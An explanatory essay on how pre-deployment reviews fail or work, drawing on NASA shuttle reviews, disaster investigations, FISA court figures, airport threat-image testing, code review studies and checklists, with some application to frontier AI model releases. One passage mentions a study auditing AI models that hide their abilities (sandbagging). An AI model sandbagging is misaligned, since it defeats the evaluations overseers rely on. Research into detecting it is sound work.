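# Designing pre-deployment reviews that catch problems instead of becoming rituals

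## What a pre-deployment review is and how it can fail

A pre-deployment review is a point in a project at which someone must approve a product before release. Engineers often call this a gate. Gates are common to spaceflight, software, data protection and computer security, and companies that build frontier models, the AI models among the most capable at the time of their development, use them too. Some gates stop serious defects, but at others reviewers approve nearly everything and mainly produce paperwork.

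NASA's Flight Readiness Review, held before each space shuttle launch, accepted one serious hazard and delayed a launch over another. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank during ascent and hit part of a booster rocket. At the review for the next mission, managers formally accepted a rationale for flying with foam losses, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). On the flight after that mission, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing all seven crew members. In February 2009, another review considered a hydrogen valve that had lost a fragment on a recent flight. The meeting ran for nearly fourteen hours and ended in a refusal to approve the launch, according to Kohut and Cohen's *Getting to "Yes"* (2013). The shuttle Discovery flew safely in March, after engineers had worked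 out how to screen the valves for cracks.

### The parts of a gate

Every gate has six parts, and the 2009 review shows all of them.

- The product is the thing up for release, in a definite version. Here it was Discovery's mission, with the valves NASA had on hand. Only twelve flight-certified valves existed, and nobody had made new ones for years.
- The evidence is whatever bears on whether the product is fit to release. NASA had impact tests, flow simulations and a probabilistic risk assessment. Some of it changed during the meeting: one participant had to tell the room that a test site had used particles softer than a real valve fragment.
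- The reviewers examine the evidence. NASA's engineering and safety organisations did this, alongside the teams responsible for the hardware.
- Somebody decides. A board of senior leaders did so at NASA, and its chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, polled each group for a "go" or "no-go" first.
- The criteria set out what the evidence has to show. NASA asked for an adequate "flight rationale", meaning a reasoned case that the flight was safe enough.
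- A refusal has a consequence. NASA had to delay the launch, at the risk of a clash with a Russian flight to the space station and a reshuffle of later missions.

The criteria include a burden of proof, which organisations often leave unwritten. It determines whether work continues or stops when the risk is not understood. During Columbia's last flight, managers required engineers who were worried about the foam strike to prove that it endangered the shuttle, according to an accident board finding quoted in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017). In 2009, engineers were able to keep Discovery on the ground by saying that they did not understand the gas flow around the valve well enough to estimate the risk.

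What happens after a refusal matters just as much. If a team can ship after reviewers say no, the review is only advisory.

### Testing, audit and monitoring

Testing produces evidence, and in a review people decide what to do about it. A test can be run without informing any decision. Rae and Alexander report that on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, the crew used the cement meant to seal the well before the last laboratory test of it had finished, so no result could have changed the decision to use it.

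An audit checks an organisation or a product against a standard, usually after the fact. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that the word "audit" has retrospective and punitive connotations, and prefers "assurance" for work that aims to improve a system as it develops. A pre-deployment review can draw on either, but it ends in a yes-or-no decision before release. People use these terms loosely; Google, for instance, describes its launch reviewers as auditing products, although they also sign off on launches.

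Monitoring begins once people are using the product. It detects escaped defects, which are serious defects that passed the review. A staged release combines monitoring with review. The developer first releases the product to a small, closely watched group, and can still pause or reverse the release. This works well for defects that appear early and cause reversible harm.

### Four kinds of review

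Much of what people know about pre-deployment gates comes from software. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application, and reports that Google has at times performed up to 70 launches a week. A dedicated team of engineers works through a checklist with the developers and signs off on launches that it considers safe. The team belongs to the part of Google responsible for keeping services running, so its members have an incentive to put reliability first.

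A privacy impact assessment is a structured study of how a project affects people's privacy. EU law requires a version called a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation that wants to use the data carries out the assessment itself. It must consult the regulator beforehand only if the risk would remain high despite its safeguards.

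Security authorisation is closer to a classic gate. In the US federal government, a senior official reads an assessment of a computer system's defences and grants or refuses an "authorization to operate". An official who grants it accepts the remaining risk on behalf of the agency.

Before releasing a frontier model, the developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. It compares the results with its safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, and its leadership decides whether to release the model. The developer reports the tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. Outsiders may take part in the testing, but the developer typically writes the criteria and makes the decision for its own product.

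Some of these reviews happen much more often than others, so lessons from one kind may not fully apply to another. Google argues that a company that launches once every three years cannot develop a mature launch process, because it never gains enough experience and its old process is out of date by the next launch. AI developers release models more often than that, but far less often than 70 times a week, and each new model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not.

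### Three failures

When a serious defect gets through a pre-deployment review, either the reviewers did not look for it, they looked but did not find it, or they found it and the organisation released the product anyway. It helps to know which happened, because each failure needs a very different remedy. More review time does not help if an executive overrules the reviewers, and a veto does not help if their tools cannot detect the defect.

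Rae and Alexander draw almost the same distinctions. They read the official investigations of four disasters and classified the safety checks that came before each one by whether anyone had performed the check and whether it had changed what the decision makers believed. They chose their cases because things had gone wrong, so their work can't show how common each failure is, but it describes very well how the failures look to the people involved.

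The simplest way a review can fail is by not looking. On Deepwater Horizon, a specialist crew was standing by to run an additional test on the cement, but flew back to shore without running it because a decision tree did not call for the test. The tree had been drawn up in advance and was too generic for the conditions at that well. An organisation can fix this kind of failure with fairly routine measures: a list of the evidence required before deployment is approved, and enough time and people to produce it.

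When a check is done but misses the problem, the failure is harder to notice than a skipped check because the records are complete. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had CT-scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the windings and rejected fewer than one percent. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution settings were too coarse to show either defect.

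More reviewers did not help, because the three organisations that examined the battery after GS Yuasa were mostly examining GS Yuasa's conclusions. GS Yuasa had concluded from a single documented test, in which engineers drove a nail through one cell, that a short circuit would not spread to the others. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its own risk analysis, and Boeing used the Thales analysis. By the time the US aviation regulator looked at the result, three companies had already found the battery safe. The official estimate was that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both failures came within the first 52,000.

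Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for checks that give people more confidence than their power to reveal problems justifies. They also apply it to cases where people saw a clear warning and explained it away. Hours before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to test whether the cement would hold. The pressure rose again, which should have meant the test had failed. The crew attributed the rise to a quirk of the equipment, took a reading from a different pipe and declared a pass. A pass criterion that nobody could reinterpret on the day might have prevented this mistake, but better instruments would not have.

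In the remaining case, people see the defect and release the product anyway. This is not always a failure. A security authorisation, for example, exists so that an official can accept a known risk and take responsibility for it. It becomes a failure when the risk exceeds what the criteria allow, or when the people who understand the risk cannot stop the release. The remedy then concerns who has the power to refuse and what consequences they face for refusing.

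It can be hard to tell whether people missed a danger or knowingly accepted it. For example, after an earlier foam strike in 1992, one NASA office closed the matter as an "accepted flight risk" and another as "not considered a flight or safety issue". The first label means that managers saw a danger and decided to tolerate it, while the second means that there was no danger. Both labels allowed the next shuttle to fly, so nobody had to settle which was right.

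Rae and Alexander favor the view that the shuttle managers did not see the danger, though they grant that some of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's language suggests irresponsible acceptance of a known risk. The board wrote that managers seemed to have become "conditioned over time" not to see foam as a threat to the flight. If that is correct, better analysis could have made a difference. The review that cleared the flight before Columbia's had a report that put the chance of losing no foam from the same spot at 99 percent. Its compilers left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of the area as flights with no loss. Investigators later put the chance of a loss at about 10 percent per flight. But if the managers already understood the danger and accepted it, a more accurate estimate would probably not have led them to ground the shuttle.

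### Rubber stamps and rituals

A rubber stamp is a single decision to approve something that the decider would have approved whatever the evidence showed. A ritual review is a process that people carry out in full but that has almost no effect on what the organisation releases. Neither term implies laziness. Analysts produced a 472-page risk assessment of the control system for Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, the device meant to shut off a runaway well, but did not consider how the preventer would actually fail.

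The idea of checking as ritual comes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Auditing spread rapidly beyond finance in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, into fields such as medicine, teaching and environmental management. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability and describes audits as "rituals of verification". He argues that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems more than the work itself, and that audits reassure people whether or not they produce knowledge. Organisations respond by reshaping their work into something an auditor can check. Critics asked what mechanism sustained these effects. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power suggests it is the audit trail, the growing record that an organisation keeps so that it can be checked, and that in turn shapes the organisation.

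Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that safety is extremely hard to measure, so evidence that people are doing safety work takes its place. An organisation that stopped doing this work could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its main business. An organisation can therefore have good reason to keep a review that finds nothing, even if the review protects no one else.

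Meeting a standard can give an organisation legal cover, and that can become the whole aim of a review. New York City requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites research suggesting that an audit can satisfy the law without fully assessing bias. The paper uses the term "audit washing" for a poor audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. Anyone relying on the result of such an audit would have been better off if it had not been done.

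Reviews also spread blame. In 2009 the Australian government launched a scheme to subsidise home insulation, and four people died on its projects within months. Industry representatives had told officials about deaths from similar work in New Zealand. The government department then hired consultants and held a series of risk workshops, but the resulting official list of risks did not include worker safety. At the later inquiry, the consultants said they had only run a process in which the department identified the risks. The department's staff said they had hired the consultants for their expertise, so neither group had taken responsibility for identifying the risks.

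*Auditing of AI* (2024) takes a more favorable view of ritual. It takes up Power's phrase and suggests that regular, transparent procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests, even when no procedure can remove every risk. That seems right, but trust is only worth building if the procedure would have found any problems that existed. The insulation workshops gave a government minister plenty of reassurance without meeting that condition.

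### The case that preparation does the work

A better defence of uneventful reviews is that teams may find and fix most problems while preparing for them. Kohut and Cohen write that an ordinary Flight Readiness Review usually ends in a unanimous "go" because engineers have already studied and resolved the technical problems. Counting only refusals would make such a review look like a ritual. Google's launch checklist works similarly. It includes a question about whether the product stores lasting data, along with an instruction to set up backups, so a team that follows it arrives at the review with one fewer defect. Rae and Alexander note that formal proofs can help in a related way, since an engineer who tries to prove that a design is safe may find a bug while trying.

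Some of this benefit may not require a gate. Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, reports that Google later turned the checklist into a self-service tool, which other teams then reused. How people prepare also depends on the review they expect. After the refusal in February 2009, NASA's engineers returned to an inspection technique they had dismissed and got it to work, since they had no other way to launch Discovery. A team that is sure of approval has less reason to do that and may well spend the time on its slides. Google also warns that engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome, in which case they prepare nothing.

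An organisation that says its gate makes teams prepare better should therefore be able to list, with dates, the defects that teams fixed because a review was coming. Unlike refusals, these fixes are hard to count unless someone records them at the time.

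## How to measure whether a review catches problems

People often judge a review by how many refusals it produces, because refusals are easy to count. For example, some complain that a change approval board, a committee outside the development team that approves changes to running systems, is useless because it approves almost everything. The UK's financial regulator has reported very high approval rates at such boards. The complaint assumes that the board approves almost everything teams bring to it, that it would refuse more often if it caught problems, and that refusing is the only useful thing it does.

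### What an approval rate can show

How often a good board refuses depends heavily on how many bad products reach it. Call the share of launches with a serious defect p. The detection rate, d, is the share of those defective launches that the review stops, counting a launch sent back for a fix as stopped. The false-stop rate, f, is the share of sound launches that the review holds back. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [pd + (1 − p)f]

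In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 launches, and 40 of them (4 percent) have a serious defect. A careful reviewer has a detection rate of 75 percent and a false-stop rate of 2 percent. A second reviewer reads nothing and stops 5 percent of launches at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective launches stopped | 30 | 2 |
| Sound launches stopped | 19 | 48 |
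| Launches approved | 951 | 950 |
| Defects that escape | 10 | 38 |

Both approve about 95 percent, but the random reviewer lets through nearly four times as many defects.

If you know that defects are common, a high approval rate is evidence that a review misses many of them. Suppose a fifth of all launches are defective and a board stops 5 percent of launches. Even if every launch it stops is defective, its detection rate is only 25 percent. So the complaint that a board approves too much may be right about a particular board, but supporting it requires an estimate of the share of launches that are defective, which the person complaining usually doesn't have.

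An unbroken run of approvals looks like stronger evidence against a review. With the same p and d and no false stops, the review stops 3 percent of launches, so its chance of approving 100 in a row is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. Its chance of approving ten in a row is 74 percent. A rubber stamp would approve every launch, so 100 straight approvals are fairly strong evidence against the review and ten are almost none. Even the figure for 100 depends on p. If only 1 percent of launches were defective, an equally good review would have a 47 percent chance of approving 100 in a row.

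A developer with four major releases a year would need 25 years to collect 100 review decisions, and by then its products and reviewers would have changed completely. It therefore cannot use approvals to judge whether its review works. Companies that build frontier AI models are in roughly this position.

### Counting changes

A board's approval rate also depends on whether the count starts with proposed or final applications. Both counts are public for the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may conduct surveillance of suspected foreign agents. The government sends the court a proposed application, hears the court's questions, and then files a final version. In 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified only eight, according to the Department of Justice (2026). But of 257 proposed applications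 for surveillance or physical searches, the court modified the orders in 82 cases, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, a total of 39 percent. The two counts cover slightly different sets of applications, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

The court had faced the complaint about approval rates before, when the press reported that it approved over 99 percent of applications. Walton (2013), its presiding judge at the time, replied in a letter to senators that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters over three months, not counting corrections of typing errors.

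The changes a review causes are a better measure than refusals, but it is hard to tell which changes the review caused. Walton conceded that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it. A team may have been about to fix the problem anyway, and both the team and the reviewers have reasons to give an account that favors them. It helps to record at the time what the product was like before the review, what the reviewer asked for, and what changed.

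Many changes made during review also have little to do with serious defects. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student code reviews, using a broader definition of "defect" than some other researchers use. They found that 75 percent did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing these defects made the code easier to understand and modify, which is useful in a long-lived product. But a review meant to stop dangerous releases could lead to hundreds of such changes and still not stop any of those releases.

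The number of problems found depends on the quality of both the review and the product, so a low count could mean a good product or a bad review. Some organisations set an expected range of defects per page and repeat the inspection if the count falls outside it. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, warn that inspectors may then be tempted to find a number within the range, whatever the state of the document.

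### Counting what got through

A company could calculate the detection rate if it knew about every escaped defect. The careful reviewer in the example stopped 30 defective launches and missed ten, so the rate is 30 out of 40. In practice, some defects take years to appear and others are never noticed. If no defects are reported in the year after release, that may only be because nobody looked. Assuming that there were none would be much the same mistake the shuttle analysts made when they counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no loss.

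One way to measure a review without waiting for harm is to recheck a sample of the products it approved. This has been done with applications approved by the surveillance court, whose judges rely on the government's word that the facts are correct. FBI agents must keep a file with a document supporting every factual claim in an application, and a supervisor signs to confirm that the file is complete. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reports on a check of 29 approved applications by the Justice Department's inspector general. The FBI could not find the files for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, with an average of about 20 each. The court was altering a large share of the applications it reviewed, but it missed these problems because it never saw the files.

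It is harder to say how many serious defects had escaped. The Justice Department and the FBI later told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four of them material, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The count depends on the threshold for seriousness, and the organisations that had made the errors applied that threshold. It would be better to define a serious defect before counting and have somebody else apply the definition. The auditors also picked the 29 applications by judgement from more than 700, so the results don't give an error rate for the whole set.

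Re-checks work best when the people being checked get no warning. The FBI and the Justice Department had their own programme for checking approved applications, but they told each field office in advance which application they would examine and let it gather documents. Horowitz points out that reviewers should find fewer unsupported facts this way than if they read the file as it stood.

An organisation with few releases needs a measure that works before release, because it will have few missed problems to count, and one of them may be the disaster the review was supposed to prevent.

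### Planting known defects

A seeded defect is a known flaw that someone plants in the review material to see whether the reviewers find it. The share they find provides an estimate of the detection rate without the need to wait for an accident. Whoever plants the defects has to keep a list and make sure they are all removed before release. It is safer to plant defects in a copy of the product or in the evidence than in the product itself.

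The estimated detection rate is rough when there are few planted problems. If reviewers find 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 39 to 78 percent. That rules out a review that finds almost everything or almost nothing, but it can't distinguish a mediocre review from a fairly good one. Finding 120 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 53 to 67 percent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar test for AI, in which a single team looked for models that hide their abilities, and acknowledges that one team and ten models were too few to estimate a detection rate.

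Making seeded defects realistic is a bigger problem than planting enough of them. The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed seeding in 1972 as a way to estimate how many real defects remain. If testers find 60 percent of the seeded defects and nine real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 15 real defects and six remain. But Briand and colleagues cite an objection that seeded defects are much easier to find, because realistic defects are hard to invent. If the testers found only 30 percent of the real defects, there were 30 and 21 remain.

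Airports use seeded defects every day. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real baggage and records whether the screener notices them. This gives screeners regular feedback and more practice spotting threats, which people tend to miss because they are so rare in real bags. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

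In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied one European airport where screeners caught 88 percent of these false threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners judged about a third unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was somewhere no attacker would put it, like a gun on top of a small purse. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65 percent of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8 percent for bags.

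Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the false images also do better on a separate certification test. Seeded defects in other reviews are probably also more reliable for comparing groups of reviewers, or for showing that a group is getting worse, than for measuring the true detection rate.

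Undercover tests at US airports produced far worse figures. Investigators posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons past security in 67 out of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. In a later round the failure rate was around 80 percent, according to a source cited by Fortune (2017). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88 percent, because the investigators were testing the whole checkpoint, including the equipment and the procedures. In one attempt a metal detector went off, but the screeners who searched the investigator missed a fake explosive taped to his back, a failure that testing people only on X-ray images would not have revealed.

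The person who plants the defects should not be accountable for the results, and should vary the defects. The US Transportation Security Administration had headquarters staff and local airport staff run the same covert tests, and *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the results of thousands of them. At passenger checkpoints, detection rates were consistently higher when local staff ran the tests. GAO's auditors saw one likely reason at one airport, where the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another airport, a screener told them that colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. The agency had been reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

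A good test is also wasted if nobody acts on the results. GAO found that headquarters inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses since 2015 to the agency's formal process for fixing them, and that the process had resolved none by September 2018.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture can estimate how many defects a product has without anyone planting defects in it. Biologists use the method to estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. In a review, two people search the same product independently, and a defect that both find counts as recaptured.

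Say one reviewer finds 12 defects and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of about half. If 10 is half of the defects, there are about 20 in total. The general formula is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 6. Together the reviewers found 16 different defects, so about four remain undiscovered.

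This works only if every defect is equally easy to find and the reviewers work independently. Suppose the product also has ten defects that neither reviewer could detect, like the flaws in the Boeing 787 batteries, which the scanners were too coarse to show. The counts would still be 12, 10 and six, and the estimate would still be 20, but the product would have 30 defects, 14 of them unseen. The reviewers' results could not reveal the error, because the undetectable defects don't affect any of the three counts.

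Weaker forms of the same problem also make the estimate too low. If some defects are obvious and others subtle, both reviewers will find the obvious ones, and the large overlap will make it look as though few defects remain. The same happens when reviewers compare notes. If they find nine defects in common instead of six, the estimate falls to 13, which is the number they have already found.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on data from software professionals at NASA who had inspected requirements documents with known defects. They applied several versions of the method to every possible combination of inspectors. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, had typical errors of 5 to 16 percent.

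That error is in the estimated total, but the decision to release depends on how many defects remain, and the same error is a much larger share of that number. If there are 30 defects, reviewers have found 24, and the estimate of the total is 16 percent too low, about one defect will seem to be left when there are six. The real errors may also have been larger, because for some of the documents the "known" defects were only those that came up later in development.

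*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the number of defects, and proposed a correction based on past experience. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) concluded that experience from real use was still needed. The first researchers to apply the method to inspections did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but people are poor judges of how many defects they have missed.

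The estimate can also be too high if reviewers describe the same defect differently and nobody notices the match. If this happens to two of the six shared defects in the example, the overlap drops to four and the estimate rises from 20 to 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that biologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem, because an error in reading a sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

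Capture-recapture is most useful as a warning. If two reviewers' findings overlap little even after careful matching, many problems probably remain to be found. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the product is sound, especially if the reviewers have similar training or use the same tools.

### The deterrence objection

Defenders of a gate that rarely stops anything can argue that its main effect is on how teams prepare, which these measures miss. In the formula, deterrence lowers p, so a gate that deterred perfectly would have no defective launches to stop. Walton made a related point about the surveillance court, saying that the government alters or withholds many applications before final submission, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them, and that the statistics on final applications leave out these cases.

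The objection is reasonable, but detection still matters because teams prepare less for a review they are sure to pass. Auditors visited eight field offices and read reports on accuracy checks that the FBI and the Justice Department had done of those offices' applications. The reports covered 42 of more than 700 applications over about five years, and FBI headquarters did not systematically use the results to judge the people responsible. It isn't surprising that the files were full of errors, although nobody knows how many there would have been without the checks.

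A company can test whether reviews deter teams from submitting defective products by varying what teams expect. At the start of each project, it could tell a randomly chosen half of its teams that they will face a full review, and the rest that they have a one-in-five chance of one. Independent examiners would then count the serious defects in every product when teams submit it, before any reviewer comments. If the teams that were sure of a review submit fewer serious defects, the expectation of a review is preventing them. The examiners would pass on whatever they found, so no product would go out with less checking than usual. The company could run the test only for a short time, because teams would soon notice that examiners were inspecting every product.

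Such a test needs about 550 launches in each group to distinguish a defect rate of 4 percent from one of 8 percent with reasonable reliability, and more if teams make several launches each and share what they learn. At its peak of 70 launches a week, Google could have reached the total of 1,100 in about four months.

A developer with a few large releases could instead randomise within a release. It would announce early which randomly chosen parts of the product reviewers will examine in depth, and then have outsiders inspect all the parts. Fewer defects in the announced parts than in the others would mean that the prospect of review had changed how people worked. But people might have neglected the other parts to achieve this, so the developer would also have to check whether the total number of defects had fallen since earlier releases.

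## What code reviews, launch checklists and approval boards find

In a code review, other programmers read the code before release. Researchers have studied code reviews for longer than launch reviews or change approval boards, and their best counts of what reviewers find come from code reviews.

### Fagan's inspections

In 1976 IBM published Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, and researchers still compare newer kinds of code review with the procedure it describes. An inspection team has about four members: the programmer who designed the software, the one who wrote the code, the one who tests it, and a moderator who runs the inspection. The moderator is a competent programmer but usually comes from an unrelated project, which helps to keep the inspection objective. The team works through five steps:

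1. Overview: the team hears an explanation of the design.
2. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, along with a ranking of the errors that recent inspections found most often and a list of clues that give those errors away.
3. Inspection: one member, usually the coder, talks through the logic and covers every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator notes the type and severity of each one. Nobody tries to fix anything yet, because Fagan thought teams worked best with one objective at a time.
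4. Rework: the designer or coder fixes the errors.
5. Follow-up: the moderator checks that every problem has a fix. If the fixes changed more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Sessions last no more than two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that. IBM's teams got through about 150 lines of operating-system code an hour. Each stage of a project also has written exit criteria, because Fagan considered a checkpoint without them "too negotiable" to control anything. Managers are not allowed to use the results to appraise programmers.

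The insurer Aetna tried inspections on a 4,439-statement program written by two programmers. The inspections found 82 percent of the known errors, and early testing found the rest. No more errors appeared in the acceptance test or the first six months of use. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, compared with the 62 that Aetna's estimating software had predicted.

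That detection rate is impressive, but it comes from one small program and excludes errors that nobody found. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. IBM warned that its results would not represent every situation.

Fagan's comparison with walk-throughs is more informative, because people read the work in both cases. In a walk-through, the author leads a group through the material, with no trained moderator, no list of common errors and no follow-up. Later testing found 38 percent fewer errors in inspected code than in code reviewed in walk-throughs. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

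Fagan believed that teams found most errors in the meeting, but Tian's *Software Quality Engineering* (2007) reports later findings that reviewers detect most defects while preparing alone and use meetings mainly to consolidate them. If so, even a well-run meeting will find very little when the reviewers haven't done the reading.

### What reviewers find now

Full inspections take a lot of time, and many companies have moved to a lighter process. A programmer submits a change through an online tool, and one or more colleagues comment on it and approve it.

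Mäntylä and Lassenius found that three quarters of review findings did not affect a program's visible behavior. They studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. At the company, about a fifth of the 388 findings were defects that could make the software fail, or eight or nine per review. The programmers had already run quick tests on the code, so the tests had missed these defects. A review that finds eight possible failures is worth doing, even if it also produces many remarks about variable names.

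Microsoft's programmers expected more from code reviews than they got. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers there, and 44 percent of each group named finding defects as the main reason for reviewing code. They also classified 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen review discussions. Only 14 percent concerned defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as more readable code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, such as a case the author had not considered, and five concerned security.

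These figures don't give a detection rate, and there may have been few serious defects to find. But the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed thought reviewers were missing things. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and overlooked a security problem.

Bacchelli and Bird trace this to how well reviewers understand the change. Programmers reported that finding defects takes more understanding than any other purpose of a review. Commenting on layout takes much less, so reviewers can still do it when the code is unfamiliar. In the survey, 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to pick up subtle defects. Nobody checked these beliefs against a count of defects, but the programmers have been through many reviews as both author and reviewer.

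In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) compared each software component's review records with the number of defects that developers fixed in it in the six months after release. They studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images.

Components tended to have fewer defects when reviewers had looked at a larger share of the changes, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Even complete coverage did not reliably prevent defects. In one release of Qt, reviewers had looked at every change in 87 percent of the components that later proved defective, compared with 90 percent of all components.

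It mattered more consistently whether reviewers engaged with the change. Components with more changes that went through without any discussion had more defects in all three releases where McIntosh and colleagues could test this. In one Qt release, their model predicted five additional defects in a component whose authors had approved at least 84 percent of their own changes, with nobody else signing off. (They rounded fractions of a defect up, so the real prediction may be a little lower.)

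A rubber-stamped change would appear in these records as an approval without comments, although some changes are too simple to need discussion. The models account for other causes of defects, such as a component's size and its past defects, but they explain less than half of the variation. Several of the least discussed Qt components existed only to support an older version of the software. The team may have shifted its attention elsewhere and neglected them, which would explain both the lack of review comments and the defects. All of this research predates the large-scale use of AI to write code.

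### How Google turned failures into questions

Google's launch reviews began as an attempt to stop new engineers from repeating old mistakes. The company's engineering staff doubled every year for several years, and a few experienced engineers volunteered to advise teams about to launch something and wrote down the questions they kept asking. In 2004 Google set up a small full-time team to do this work. The team averaged five engineers, and Google estimates that it handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years, or about two a week per engineer. New members needed around six months of training, because even simple questions could have complicated histories and answers with many implications.

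Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, includes specific questions about what happens when a machine, a rack of machines, or the network between two data centres fails, and how each server will detect that another server it relies on has stopped working. It also warns developers not to crash the mail servers by having their own code email them alerts, a warning that seems to come from a specific incident.

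A question like "What happens when a rack fails?" is hard to answer unless someone knows or finds out, whereas a team can say yes to "Is the service reliable?" without checking anything.

The list also kept growing, and within two years its requirements were long and complex. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval. Google later settled on two rules. Anyone who wanted to add a question had to justify it, ideally with a past launch disaster, and every instruction had to be concrete and practical for developers to follow. Once or twice a year, a team member checked the whole list for obsolete items. Shared tools also shortened the list. When Google built a standard system for limiting how many requests a user can make, long sections shrank to one line telling teams to use it.

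Reviewers also began matching the checklist to the launch's risk. A feature that needed no new server programs and would raise traffic by less than 10 percent got an almost trivial checklist. By 2008 about 30 percent of reviews were in this low-risk group, which left more time for the others.

A list built from past failures is less useful for a new kind of product. Google could fix a bug in Gmail within hours or days by sending new code to people's browsers, but it could not do the same with phones. So before launching Android, the reviewers asked mobile specialists which existing questions still applied and what was missing.

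Despite all this pruning, by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service at Google "had become a legend". Google's account gives the number of launches, but not how many serious defects the reviews stopped or let through. It is good evidence that a few people can run a demanding review at high volume, but much weaker evidence about what share of serious defects the review catches.

### The surgical checklist

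Surgery has better data on how checklists affect results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and counts the sponges afterwards. Everyone also introduces themselves by name and role.

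*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covered 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the major complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent. Ontario, Canada, introduced the checklist in its hospitals in 2010, but deaths and complications there fell so little that the change could have been chance.

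*International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* points to Ontario's rapid rollout and the lack of organised help for its hospitals. The eight hospitals had much more support. Each had a local project leader and management's backing, and the researchers told each leader where the hospital was falling short, supplied training and visited in person. Even then, staff carried out all six safety steps that the researchers tracked for only 57 percent of patients, up from 34 percent. A hospital given only a list and a deadline could easily end up with a ritual. In South Carolina, which ran a sustained statewide programme, deaths fell by 22 percent.

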